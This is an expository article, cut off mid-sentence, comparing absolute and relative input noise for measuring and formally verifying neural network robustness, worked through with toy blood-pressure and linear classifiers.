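# Relative and absolute input noise in measuring the robustness of neural networks

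## Input noise and how much of it a network tolerates

The noise tolerance of a neural network is the largest disturbance of its input that leaves its answer unchanged. There are two common ways to measure the size of a disturbance. Absolute noise can shift an input by up to a fixed amount, and relative noise by up to a percentage of the input's value. For example, if a blood pressure monitor shows 120 millimetres of mercury, absolute noise of 5 units gives the network a reading between 115 and 125, and relative noise of 5 per cent gives one between 114 and 126. At a reading of 40, the absolute range is 35 to 45 but the relative range is only 38 to 42, while at 200 the relative range is the wider one. Most published work uses absolute noise. Researchers need to know how much this choice changes the tolerance they measure, and whether it can change which of two networks looks more robust.

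*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) notes that networks in vehicle control and airborne collision avoidance often work from noisy sensor data. Such a network is unreliable if its answer changes when the input varies within the sensor's ordinary error.

### From a list of numbers to a label

A trained classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. Each number is called an input (or feature), such as a pixel's brightness, and the whole list is called a sample. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) uses notation in which the network computes one score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The network computes these scores in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. This function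 is very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The weights and constants are set during training and then stay fixed.

Most of the definitions can be illustrated with a toy classifier that takes an upper and a lower blood pressure and labels them "normal" or "alarm". "Normal" always scores 210, and "alarm" scores the sum of the two readings. A patient with readings of 120 and 80 gives "alarm" a score of 200, so the answer is "normal". The decision boundary is the set of samples at which the two highest scores tie, which here is the straight line where the readings add up to 210. In a real network, the boundary is usually a bent surface in a space with one dimension per input, but noise still changes the answer when it moves the sample across the boundary.

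### Measuring a disturbance of several inputs

With more than one input, "how large" needs a rule for combining the changes. Suppose noise turns the sample (120, 80) into (123, 76), so that one input rises by 3 and the other falls by 4. Three rules are usual:

- The L1 norm adds the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L-infinity norm takes the largest single change: 4.

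The most common form of absolute noise is a limit on the L-infinity norm, which lets every input move by up to the limit, whatever the others do. Under the L1 and L2 norms, a larger change to one input leaves less room for changes to the others. In the toy classifier, the sum has to rise by 10 before the sample reaches the boundary. Under L-infinity a limit of 5 is enough, since both readings can rise by 5. Under L2 the same move has length √50, about 7.1, and no shorter move reaches the boundary. Under L1 the limit has to be 10. The network therefore tolerates 5, 7.1 or 10 units on the same patient, depending on the norm. Every disturbance within a given L1 or L2 limit also lies within the L-infinity limit of the same size, as Naseer (2025) illustrates for two inputs in *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained …*, so the L-infinity tolerance is never larger than the other two.

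### Robustness and tolerance

The perturbation set of a sample contains every noisy version of it that a test allows. For the patient above and an L-infinity limit of 5, it is the square of all pairs with an upper reading from 115 to 125 and a lower one from 75 to 85. A network is robust at a noise level if it gives the same correct answer for every member of the perturbation set of that size. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, express this condition in terms of scores, requiring the original label to score higher than every other label everywhere in the set. Naseer leaves out samples that the network mislabels without noise, because there is no correct answer for noise to change.

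The per-input tolerance is the largest noise level at which the network stays robust for one sample. ("Input" is used loosely here to mean the whole sample.) *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) calls this quantity pointwise robustness, and *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) calls it the critical ε, where ε is the noise level. The toy classifier is still robust at 5 units if a tie counts as "normal". If a tie counts as a changed label, as in Fawzi and colleagues, the classifier is robust at every level below 5 but not at 5, so there is no largest level. Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the quantity as the lower limit (the infimum) of the levels at which the network fails, which is 5 under either convention.

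Raising the noise level adds members to the perturbation set and never removes any. A network that is robust at 5 is therefore also robust at 4, and one that fails at 6 also fails at 7. This lets Bosman and colleagues search for the tolerance on a grid of noise levels, narrowing the range with each check. They record the highest grid level the network tolerates, so if the true tolerance is 0.0035 and the neighbouring grid points are 0.003 and 0.005, they record 0.003.

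The network tolerance is the smallest per-input tolerance among the correctly classified samples tested. *FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) reports such a figure for a small medical classifier, giving the noise level at which none of its correctly classified test samples changes label. Testing more samples can lower this minimum but never raise it. Because the tolerance depends on both the network and the samples, the tolerances of two networks tested on different samples are not strictly comparable.

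The minimum is also only one way to summarize many tolerances in a single number. Suppose network A tolerates 2, 6, 8 and 24 units of noise on four samples, and network B tolerates 5 units on each.

| Summary | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (network tolerance) | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 5 |
| Share of samples robust at 5 units | 75% | 100% |
| Share of samples robust at 6 units | 75% | 0% |

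Network B has the higher minimum tolerance, and network A has the higher mean. The share of robust samples is higher for B at 5 units but much higher for A at 6. All of these figures are correct. The minimum is useful to someone who cannot accept a single failure among the listed samples, while a high mean can be due almost entirely to one very robust sample, here the one with a tolerance of 24. Bosman and colleagues object to the share because someone must pick the noise level in advance, often without knowing what level is acceptable. They prefer to report the whole distribution of tolerances. The share is also ambiguous because some studies count misclassified samples in the total and others drop them. If network A had been given a fifth sample and misclassified it before any noise was added, its share at 5 units would be 60 per cent under the first rule and 75 per cent under the second.

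Papers can also use the same name for different measures. Bastani and colleagues define "adversarial severity" as the mean tolerance over only the samples that fail within a chosen noise level. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) attributes the term to them but describes it as the mean over all samples. For network A and a noise level of 7 units, the first definition gives 4 (the mean of 2 and 6) and the second gives 10.

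### Worst-case noise and random noise

All the tolerances so far assume worst-case noise, which may take any value within its limit, including the most harmful. Random noise comes from a probability distribution and is usually much less harmful. If each reading in the toy classifier can move by up to 6 units, then in the worst case both rise by 6, the sum reaches 212, and the alarm sounds, so the network is not robust at this level. But if the two errors are drawn independently, with every value between −6 and +6 equally likely, the alarm sounds only when they add up to more than 10, which happens in 1 draw out of 72, or about 1.4 per cent of the time.

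The gap between a network's tolerance of random noise and its tolerance of worst-case noise widens as the number of inputs grows. Fawzi and colleagues move a sample in a random direction until its label changes, and measure the distance in the L2 norm. For a network with d inputs, this distance is roughly √d times the shortest distance to the boundary, provided that the boundary is nearly flat. This is because a random direction in a space of many dimensions runs mostly parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of each step leads towards it. For an image of 10,000 pixels the factor is about 100, though it can vary a good deal from one random direction to another.

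Tolerance to random noise and tolerance to worst-case noise are different quantities. The worst-case figure may be too pessimistic for a sensor that nobody is attacking, but noise can do harm without being the worst possible. Fawzi and colleagues also consider noise that can take its most harmful value within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1 per cent of the full number of dimensions, the factor of 100 drops to 10.

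### Testing and verification

Testing means running the network on some noisy versions of a sample and checking the answers. It can find a failure but cannot show that there is none, because a perturbation set normally has far more members than anyone can try. Someone who tests the toy classifier at 6 units with fifty random draws has about an even chance of seeing no failure. Searches that follow the slope of the scores towards the boundary are far better at finding failures than random draws, but they cannot rule failures out either. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls the step from "the attack found nothing" to "the model is robust" invalid, since it treats an unsuccessful search as a statement about every member of the set.

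Formal verification aims to prove that statement. As Ren and colleagues define it, a verifier either certifies that the property holds for the whole perturbation set or returns a counterexample, a noisy sample that violates it. For the toy classifier, the proof takes one line: under noise of at most 4 units per reading, the sum cannot exceed 208. For a real network, Ren and colleagues build on a method called branch and bound, which works roughly as follows.

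1. The verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, meaning the score of the correct label minus the best rival score, over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete.
2. If the bound is negative, nothing follows yet, because the bound is cruder than the truth. The verifier picks one ReLU and splits the problem into the case where the number entering it is negative and the case where it is not. Within each case that ReLU is a plain linear function, so the bound usually tightens.
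3. The verifier repeats this on each case until it has proved them all or found a real failure.

Every split can double the number of cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* states that for some networks any complete verifier (one that always reaches an answer if it runs long enough) needs time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Bosman and colleagues add that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of weights. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) described the field as an open problem. The competition gives a verification tool 10 points for a correct answer, −150 for a wrong one, and 0 if it runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

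Testing alone may overestimate a network's tolerance, and proofs alone may underestimate it. A failure at 6 units shows that the tolerance is below 6, and a proof at 4 units shows that it is at least 4. The true value lies between the smallest known failure and the largest proved level. Ladner and colleagues warn that, because computers round their arithmetic, a counterexample very close to the boundary can count as one on one machine and not on another. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the stated set. The organisers stopped this in 2026, since a slightly larger set is a different problem and may contain a failure that the original does not.

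### Normalisation

Networks usually receive inputs that have been rescaled so that, for example, blood pressure in the hundreds and body temperature in the thirties have similar scales. The value before rescaling is the raw input, and the value after it is the normalised input. The two usual rescaling methods both take their constants from the training data.

Standardization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If the upper blood pressure has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20 in the training data, a reading of 120 becomes (120 − 130) / 20 = −0.5. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, which puts the training values between 0 and 1. With a minimum of 80 and a maximum of 180, the same reading becomes (120 − 80) / (180 − 80) = 0.4.

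Noise can enter before or after this step. An error of 5 units in the raw reading is 0.25 on the first scale and 0.05 on the second. According to Naseer, verification studies mostly add noise to the normalised input. A noise level stated this way corresponds to a different raw error for each input. On the second scale, 0.05 means 5 units of upper blood pressure, but 4 units of lower blood pressure if the latter ranged from 40 to 120 in the training data.

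## Absolute and relative noise defined

A sample is a list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, and the noise n₁, n₂, … is a matching list. The network receives xᵢ + nᵢ instead of xᵢ. The two worst-case models limit the noise on each input i as follows.

- Absolute noise of level e: |nᵢ| ≤ e
- Relative noise of level p per cent: |nᵢ| ≤ (p/100) × |xᵢ|

The bars mean "size without sign", so the noise can raise or lower an input. The level e has the same unit as the input, while p has no unit.

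Naseer defines relative noise with a formula that amounts to nᵢ = 0.01 × p × xᵢ, and applies it to raw inputs. Here p is the noise itself, as a percentage of the value, so it must be able to be negative or positive. Noise of up to 5 per cent means every p from −5 to +5. Each input also needs its own p. If all inputs shared one, noise could only scale the whole sample up or down, so (100, 2) could become (105, 2.1) but not (105, 1.9). Naseer's small example of noise on a network's inputs has two possible values for each input and four combinations, which is consistent with the inputs varying separately.

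### The shape of the perturbation set

With two inputs, absolute noise gives a square centred on the sample. With three it gives a cube, and with more a hypercube. Relative noise gives a rectangle or a box whose sides are proportional to the sample's values. For the sample (100, 2), with e = 5 and p = 5, the sets are:

| Noise | First input | Second input | Sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 5 units | 95 to 105 | −3 to 7 | 10 and 10 |
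| Relative, 5 per cent | 95 to 105 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 10 and 0.2 |

The first input can change by the same amount in both cases. The second can change by up to 2.5 times its value under absolute noise, but only by up to 5% of its value under relative noise. The square of possible inputs under absolute noise therefore has an area of 100, while the rectangle under relative noise has an area of 2.

Unlike the square, the rectangle has dimensions that depend on the sample. It is 20 by 0.2 at (200, 2) and 10 by 10 at (100, 100), where it coincides with the square. An absolute and a relative noise level can give the same set only if all the inputs in the sample have the same size, so no fixed rule converts one level into the other.

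### Random versions

Additive Gaussian noise draws each nᵢ from a bell curve with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ. Multiplicative Gaussian noise multiplies each input xᵢ by a random factor 1 + zᵢ, where zᵢ has mean 0 and standard deviation s. The network then receives xᵢ + xᵢzᵢ, so the noise is xᵢzᵢ and its variance is s²xᵢ², proportional to the square of the input. *Whiteout* (2016) rewrites multiplicative noise the same way for the numbers passed between a network's layers, where noise during training can help the network generalize. It warns that multiplicative noise can make already large values extreme.

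For the sample (100, 2), with σ = 5 and s = 0.05, additive and multiplicative noise both have a standard deviation of 5 on the first input. On the second input, the standard deviation is 5 for additive noise and 0.1 for multiplicative noise. Additive noise makes the second input negative in about 34 per cent of draws, while multiplicative noise practically never does.

Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so σ and s are not limits in the way that e and p are. With σ = 5, at least one of two inputs moves by more than 5 units in about 53 per cent of draws, and with 100 inputs this is almost certain to happen. A proof that a network is robust at e = 5 therefore does not cover Gaussian noise with σ = 5. Random noise can be kept within the limit by drawing each nᵢ uniformly from −e to +e, or each percentage uniformly from −p to +p.

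*Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) applies both versions of Gaussian noise to inputs while training a network to tell two types of circles apart. Without noise, the network classified all training samples correctly but only 75.7 per cent of test samples. Additive noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 improved the test result, and too much noise made it worse. The study uses noise to aid training, which is different from measuring how much noise the trained network tolerates.

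### Zeros and signs

Relative noise never changes an input of zero, because any percentage of zero is zero. It also barely changes values close to zero. At 10 per cent, for example, an input of 0.001 can change by only 0.0001. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, use this property to alter the ink of a handwritten digit without changing the blank background. Absolute noise can change an input of zero as much as any other input.

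Relative noise below 100 per cent cannot change the sign of an input, because it multiplies the value by a positive factor between 1 − p/100 and 1 + p/100. At exactly 100 per cent the value can reach zero, and above that its sign can change. Absolute noise can flip the sign when e exceeds |xᵢ|, as it does for the second input of (100, 2). If that input is a concentration or a weight, some members of the perturbation set are physically impossible unless the tester cuts the range off at zero. Multiplicative Gaussian noise can flip a sign at any s, because zᵢ can fall below −1. The chance is negligible at s = 0.05 but about 2.3 per cent at s = 0.5.

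The definition uses the absolute value of xᵢ because inputs can be negative. If an input is −40 and p is 10, the limit is 4 and the input can range from −44 to −36. Without the absolute value, the limit would be −4, which no change could meet because the size of a change can't be negative.

It is easy to make the same mistake in a program that computes the lower and upper ends of the range as 0.9 × xᵢ and 1.1 × xᵢ. For −40 these are −36 and −44, so the "lower" end is above the upper one and the range is empty. This matters for verification because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool proves a property by showing that no counterexample satisfies the specification. No counterexample can satisfy an empty range, so this sign error could let a tool "prove" that any network is robust.

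Standardization routinely produces negative inputs, such as the −0.5 that represented a blood pressure of 120 earlier. Ten per cent of that input's magnitude is 0.05, or 1 unit of blood pressure at the standard deviation of 20, whereas 10 per cent of the raw reading is 12 units. A reading of 130, the mean in that example, is normalised to 0 and would get no noise. A relative noise level is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies whether it is a percentage of the raw or the normalised input.

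### Relative noise as absolute noise on a logarithm

For positive inputs, relative noise is the same thing as absolute noise on the logarithm of the input. Multiplying a number by a factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the number's logarithm. Relative noise of 10 per cent multiplies an input by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, so it adds anything from ln 0.9 = −0.105 to ln 1.1 = +0.095 to the natural logarithm. These limits do not depend on the input:

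| Input | Range at 10 per cent | Logarithm of input | Range of logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 to 110 | 4.605 | 4.500 to 4.700 |
| 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.693 | 0.588 to 0.788 |

On logarithmic axes, the perturbation set is thus a square of the same size for every sample with positive inputs.

The lower limit is further from the sample than the upper one, so the sample is not exactly in the middle of the square. The difference hardly matters at small percentages (1 per cent becomes −0.01005 to +0.00995), but it is large at 50 per cent (−0.693 to +0.405). As p approaches 100, the lower limit tends to minus infinity, because zero has no logarithm. A negative input has no real logarithm, but the same argument works for the logarithm of its absolute value if p is below 100.

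Some networks take the logarithm of an input as part of normalisation, usually because the raw values span several orders of magnitude. Absolute noise on the logarithm is a form of relative noise on the raw value. An absolute noise level of 0.1 on a natural logarithm can lower the raw value by up to 9.5 per cent or raise it by up to 10.5 per cent. On a base-10 logarithm, the same level can lower it by up to 20.6 per cent or raise it by up to 25.9 per cent.

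### Checking either model with the same verifier

A verifier that accepts a lower and an upper bound for each input can check both noise models. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the usual task as a condition on the inputs, most often linear bounds, and a condition on the outputs. Relative noise fits this form because the sample is known before the check begins, so (p/100) × |xᵢ| is a fixed number that can be subtracted from and added to xᵢ to get the bounds.

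Most verifiers read such tasks in a common language called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example with one line for each input's lower and upper bounds, followed by a condition on the outputs. For the sample (100, 2) at a noise level of 5, the first line would give a range of 95 to 105 under either model. The second would give −3 to 7 for absolute noise and 1.9 to 2.1 for relative noise. Neither e nor p appears in the file, so the verifier cannot determine which noise model the user chose.

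The language lists the inputs one by one even when all have the same limit. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that this makes a robustness query for an image with 792 inputs a couple of thousand lines long. Listing inputs separately also means that unequal limits take no more text than equal ones. Verifiers have handled unequal limits from early on. The oldest benchmark in the field, the aircraft collision-avoidance controller ACAS Xu, has properties that confine distance, angles and speeds each to its own interval.

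Commercial software works the same way. MathWorks' MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* takes arrays of lower and upper bounds. The examples in its documentation subtract a fixed amount from every pixel to get the lower bounds and add the same amount to get the upper bounds. One example raises the amount from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.005 and finds that 0.06 is the highest level at which the function can prove that a particular handwritten digit keeps its label. To look for a relative tolerance instead, a user would change only the lines that compute the bounds.

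Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, used an existing general-purpose verifier, NNV. They let sensor readings vary by a percentage of the actual value, for one sensor or all of them, and at one moment or throughout the recording. They classify all four kinds of noise under the L-infinity norm, so the term may not mean that a paper used a fixed amount of noise.

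If the network expects normalised inputs, the user has to convert the bounds as well. Relative noise of 5 per cent on a raw blood pressure of 120 gives bounds of 114 and 126, which become −0.8 and −0.2 after the standardisation above. The verifier can then check relative noise on the raw input using only the converted bounds.

The algorithm is the same for both noise models, but one query may be much harder than the other. Wider intervals usually leave more ReLUs whose input could have either sign, and a branch-and-bound verifier has to split on these. The verifier may therefore prove robustness for the thin rectangle around (100, 2) but run out of time on the square.

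### Weighted bounds

Absolute and relative noise are both special cases of the limit |nᵢ| ≤ ε × wᵢ, in which each input has a weight wᵢ. Setting every weight to 1 gives absolute noise, and setting wᵢ = |xᵢ| gives relative noise with ε = p/100. Setting each weight to the spread of its feature over the dataset gives feature-scaled noise. Beerens and Higham use this general form and write each change as its weight times a new variable, nᵢ = wᵢvᵢ. The limit then becomes an L-infinity limit of ε on the vᵢ, so a search method built for absolute noise needs only a rescaling to handle relative noise.

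The weights can also come from the network. In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) set a separate limit for each input and look for the largest-volume box around a sample in which they can prove that the label stays the same. They compare these boxes with equal-sided ones by taking the geometric mean of the limits. For a network that classified handwritten digits, with pixels scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the average limit after ordinary training was 0.0309 for equal-sided boxes and 0.0350 for unequal ones. After training on worst-case noise, the averages for the same architecture were 0.0507 and 0.1404. A single absolute level can therefore greatly understate how much noise a network tolerates on some of its inputs.

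Relative noise may not describe that room any better. Liu and colleagues also compared the shapes of the boxes for different images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of limits have identical proportions and averages about 0.75 for random sets. The mean was 0.977 for the ordinary network and 0.996 for the one trained on noise. The boxes therefore had nearly the same proportions across images, whereas a relative-noise box takes its proportions from the values in each image. For these networks, one fixed weight per pixel seems more accurate than a weight that follows the pixel's value.

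In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) weight the noise using the training data or expert knowledge. They multiply the noise n by a matrix Ω and require ‖Ωn‖ ≤ ε. If Ω is diagonal, input i can change by at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ. In one version, they allow larger changes to inputs that correlate more strongly with the label. In another, they forbid changes to features of a program file that an attacker cannot alter. Relative noise would need Ωᵢᵢ = 1/|xᵢ|, which is undefined when the input is zero. Off-diagonal entries can also allow larger changes when two correlated inputs move together. Absolute and relative noise cannot do this because they limit each input separately.

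The same ε permits different amounts of noise under different weights. To compare training methods fairly, Erdemir and colleagues chose a separate ε for each, so that the average L2 size of the noise was about equal. In this comparison, networks trained with weighted noise detected disguised Windows malware more often than networks trained with equal limits.

Random noise can have weights too. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a sample, takes the network's most common answer, and proves that this answer holds within some distance of the sample. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) extended such proofs to regions with a different width for each input. They certified larger volumes but acknowledged that equal-width proofs are easier to compare, since a single radius describes each one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*,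 a 2025 paper, fits the noise on each pixel to a pattern, to the whole dataset or to the individual sample. Noise fitted to the dataset was usually weaker over the key area of the image, except on ImageNet, a photo collection whose images vary so much that the method apparently found no constant key area.

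## How the choice changes the measured tolerance

For a network and a sample that it labels correctly, let a be the absolute tolerance, as an L-infinity limit, and let r be the relative tolerance as a fraction, so that r = 0.2 means 20 per cent. Both measure the distance to the same decision boundary. A tester finds a by growing a cube around the sample until it touches the boundary, and finds r in the same way with a box whose sides are proportional to the inputs. The sample's values limit how far the two results can diverge, and the network determines where they fall within those limits. The small networks in the examples below are invented, so their tolerances are calculated rather than measured.

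### Limits that hold for every network

Let m be the size of the smallest input in the sample, ignoring signs, and M the size of the largest. Then, for any network,

r × m ≤ a ≤ r × M

The proof fits each perturbation set inside the other.

1. The cube inside the box. Relative noise of level r lets input i move by r × |xᵢ|, which is at least r × m for every input. A cube with limit r × m therefore fits inside the box. If the network keeps its answer everywhere in the box, it also keeps it everywhere in the cube, so a is at least r × m.
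2. The box inside the cube. Relative noise of level a/M lets input i move by a × |xᵢ|/M, which is at most a. This box therefore fits inside the cube with limit a. If the network keeps its answer everywhere in the cube, it also keeps it everywhere in the box, so r is at least a/M, which is the same as a ≤ r × M.

If a tie counts as a changed label, the network fails at exactly a and r, but the same steps work for every level just below them. The proof does not depend on any property of the network, so the result holds for any number of layers and any shape of boundary.

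The toy blood pressure classifier from earlier sounds the alarm when two readings add up to more than 210. For the patient with readings of 120 and 80, the absolute tolerance is 5 units, because readings of 125 and 85 add up to 210. The relative tolerance is 5 per cent, because readings of 126 and 84 also add up to 210. The inequality gives 4 ≤ 5 ≤ 6.

Rearranging the inequality gives bounds on the relative tolerance from the absolute one: a/M ≤ r ≤ a/m. For this patient, if a = 5, r is between 4.2 and 6.25 per cent. The upper bound is M/m times the lower one, or 1.5 times here. For the sample (100, 2), the factor is 50, so an absolute tolerance of 1 unit is compatible with any relative tolerance from 1 to 50 per cent.

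The inequality also holds for network tolerances if m and M are the smallest and largest input sizes in the whole test set. Naseer and colleagues report a tolerance of ±11 per cent for a network that uses gene readings to tell two types of leukaemia apart. The absolute tolerance could be anywhere from 11 per cent of the smallest reading in the tested samples to 11 per cent of the largest.

If any input is zero, then m = 0 and the left-hand side guarantees only that a is at least zero. The first step of the proof fails because the box has no width in the direction of the zero input, so no cube fits inside it. Suppose a network outputs "yes" as long as the second input is below 0.5, and the sample is (10, 0). The absolute tolerance is 0.5, but the relative tolerance is infinite because no percentage of zero can reach 0.5. An input close to zero can also make the relative tolerance very large.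 At (10, 0.001), the absolute tolerance is 0.499 and the relative tolerance is 49,900 per cent. If every input is zero, the box is a single point, and every network has infinite relative tolerance.

### Linear scores

For a linear score, both tolerances have exact formulas. Suppose that a network chooses between two labels by the sign of

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where the w's are weights and b is a constant. Noise changes the answer when it moves f to zero, so it has to change f by |f|. The change it causes is w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …, and worst-case noise gives every term the same sign, so that nothing cancels.

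Under absolute noise of level e, each term can be as large as e × |wᵢ|. The total is e × Σ|wᵢ|, where Σ means the sum over all inputs. This equals |f| at

a = |f| / Σ|wᵢ|

Under relative noise of level r, each term can be as large as r × |wᵢxᵢ|, so the total equals |f| at

r = |f| / Σ|wᵢxᵢ|

For the toy classifier, f is 210 minus the sum of the two readings, so both weights are −1. For the patient above, f is 10, and the formulas give a = 10/2 = 5 and r = 10/200 = 5 per cent, as before.

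Dividing a by r gives Σ|wᵢ||xᵢ| / Σ|wᵢ|, which is an average of the input sizes weighted by |wᵢ|. An average lies between the smallest and largest values, so a lies between r × m and r × M, as in the general inequality. It is close to r × M if the network relies on its large inputs, and close to r × m if it relies on its small ones.

Relative tolerance is very low when large contributions nearly cancel. Take f = x₁ − x₂ at the sample (1000, 999). The absolute tolerance is 0.5, but the relative tolerance is 1/1999, or 0.05 per cent. If an earlier step had subtracted the two readings and given the network only the difference, 1, the boundary would be at 0 and the relative tolerance would be 100 per cent. The relative tolerance of the same decision can therefore depend on whether the subtraction happens inside the network or before it.

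With more than two labels, each rival label has its own f, and the tolerance is the smallest of the results. The rival label that gives the smallest result can differ between absolute and relative noise.

For a ReLU network, the formulas are exact if no ReLU switches on or off inside the perturbation set. Otherwise they are estimates based on the slopes of the scores at the sample. Beerens and Higham use these slopes to search for harmful noise, recomputing them after each small step. Their search for the smallest relative noise tends to change every input by its full permitted percentage, as in the formula's worst case. This noise was easy to see in images, so they added a version of the search that keeps the L2 size of the change small.

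### Two networks can change places

For example, two networks, P and Q, classify the sample (10, 1), for which the correct answer is "yes". P answers "yes" if the first input is above 8, and Q answers "yes" if the second input is above 0.5.

| Network | Change that reaches the boundary | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | First input falls from 10 to 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Q | Second input falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

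P tolerates four times as much absolute noise as Q, but Q tolerates two and a half times as much relative noise as P. The two networks reach the two bounds of the general inequality because P uses only the largest input, so a = r × 10, and Q uses only the smallest, so a = r × 1.

A large enough lead rules out such a reversal. If network A has absolute tolerance a_A on a sample, its relative tolerance is at least a_A/M. If network B has absolute tolerance a_B on the same sample, its relative tolerance is at most a_B/m. So A has the higher relative tolerance whenever a_A/a_B is greater than M/m. At (10, 1), the lead would have to exceed a factor of 10, but P leads by only a factor of 4. For the patient with readings of 120 and 80, a lead of more than a factor of 1.5 is enough, and if all inputs have the same size, the order cannot change. The rule also applies to network tolerances, with m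 and M taken over the whole test set, but it is often useless there. If the test set contains inputs of 500 and 0.1, the lead has to exceed a factor of 5,000.

Even when the ranking of two networks stays the same, the gap between them can depend on the shape of the perturbation set. Liu and colleagues also compared their ordinary and noise-trained networks on a single handwritten digit. The noise-trained network's tolerance was about 41 per cent higher when all pixels shared one limit, which makes the set a cube, and its average tolerance was more than three times as high when each pixel had its own limit. The comparison did not use relative noise, but it shows that measuring with a cube can miss most of the difference between two networks.

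The two tests can also be combined in one network, which outputs "yes" only if the first input is above 8 and the second is above 0.5. At (10, 1), the network's absolute tolerance is 0.5, because the second input reaches its threshold first as the noise grows. Its relative tolerance is 20 per cent, because under relative noise the first input does. The choice of noise model therefore changes which input looks more sensitive. Naseer calls an input insensitive to a given noise if applying that noise to this input alone never changes the label. She suggests that designers could use such results to reserve costly, precise measurements for the sensitive inputs. For this network, designers who tested with absolute noise would buy a better sensor for the second input, while those who tested with relative noise would buy one for the first.

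### Two samples can change places

Switching between relative and absolute noise can also change which of two samples has the higher measured tolerance, even for a single network. One example is the network f = x₁ − x₂, which gives the label "first" if x₁ is larger and "second" if x₂ is larger.

| Sample | f | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8) | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/18 = 11.1% |
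| (1, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | 0.8/1.2 = 66.7% |

Absolute noise of 1 moves (10, 8) to a tie at (9, 9), and absolute noise of 0.4 moves (1, 0.2) to a tie at (0.6, 0.6). The sample (10, 8) therefore tolerates more absolute noise, but it tolerates much less relative noise because its two inputs differ by only a small fraction of their size.

The network tolerance, the smaller of the two samples' tolerances, is 0.4 in absolute terms, set by (1, 0.2), and 11.1 per cent in relative terms, set by (10, 8). An engineer who wanted to improve the network by working on its weakest sample would therefore start with a different sample depending on the measure used.

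The choice of noise model can also change which class looks more fragile. Swapping the two inputs of the second sample gives (0.2, 1), which has the same tolerances but the label "second". Suppose that this sample and (10, 8) are typical of their classes. Absolute noise of 0.7 changes only the label of (0.2, 1), while relative noise of 20 per cent changes only the label of (10, 8). Naseer calls a network biased if some level of noise changes the labels of one class but not those of another, so this network is biased under both noise models, but in opposite directions.

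Her related definition of "robustness bias" concerns whether the classes are equally far from the decision boundary, but it does not specify how to measure the distance. *UnbiasedNets* (2023), a paper by Naseer and three co-authors on reducing this bias, uses an L-infinity limit, whereas the leukaemia study uses percentages. A class that looks disadvantaged under one method may not under the other, particularly if its samples have unusually large or small values.

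### Multiplying the whole sample

With f = x₁ − x₂, the samples (10, 8) and (1, 0.8) have the same relative tolerance, 11.1 per cent, but their absolute tolerances are 1 and 0.1. In any ReLU network without bias terms (constants normally added to the weighted sums), multiplying a sample by a positive number c multiplies its absolute tolerance by c and leaves its relative tolerance unchanged.

The proof starts with a single ReLU. If every number entering its weighted sum is multiplied by c, the sum is also multiplied by c. The sum keeps its sign, so the ReLU's output is multiplied by c too. The same holds for each later layer, up to the scores. Since every score is multiplied by c, the highest one remains the highest.

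Suppose that noise n changes the label of sample x. The scores for cx + cn are c times the scores for x + n, so noise cn changes the label of cx. Dividing by c proves the converse, so the noises that change the label of cx are exactly c times those that change the label of x. Each is c times as large in absolute terms but the same percentage of each input value, because cnᵢ/cxᵢ = nᵢ/xᵢ.

*Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) proves that multiplying the input of a bias-free network by any positive number leaves its predicted label unchanged. *Equivariance-based self-supervised learning for audio signal recovery from clipped measurements* (2024) uses the scaling property of a bias-free network to repair recordings whose loudest parts a device has cut off. Doubling the network's input doubles its output, but the whole system does not scale this way, because the device cuts the signal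 at a fixed level.

A louder recording or a brighter picture can thus have a higher absolute tolerance even though the network is no better at classifying it. Relative tolerance removes this effect. For networks without biases, it also cannot exceed 100 per cent if a tie counts as a changed label, because noise of 100 per cent can set every input to zero, and all the scores then tie at zero.

Most networks do have bias terms. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) gives the rule for them: multiplying the sample by c gives c times the scores that the original sample would get if every bias were divided by c. Biases therefore matter less and less as the sample grows. A bias of −1 in the example, so that f = x₁ − x₂ − 1, gives:

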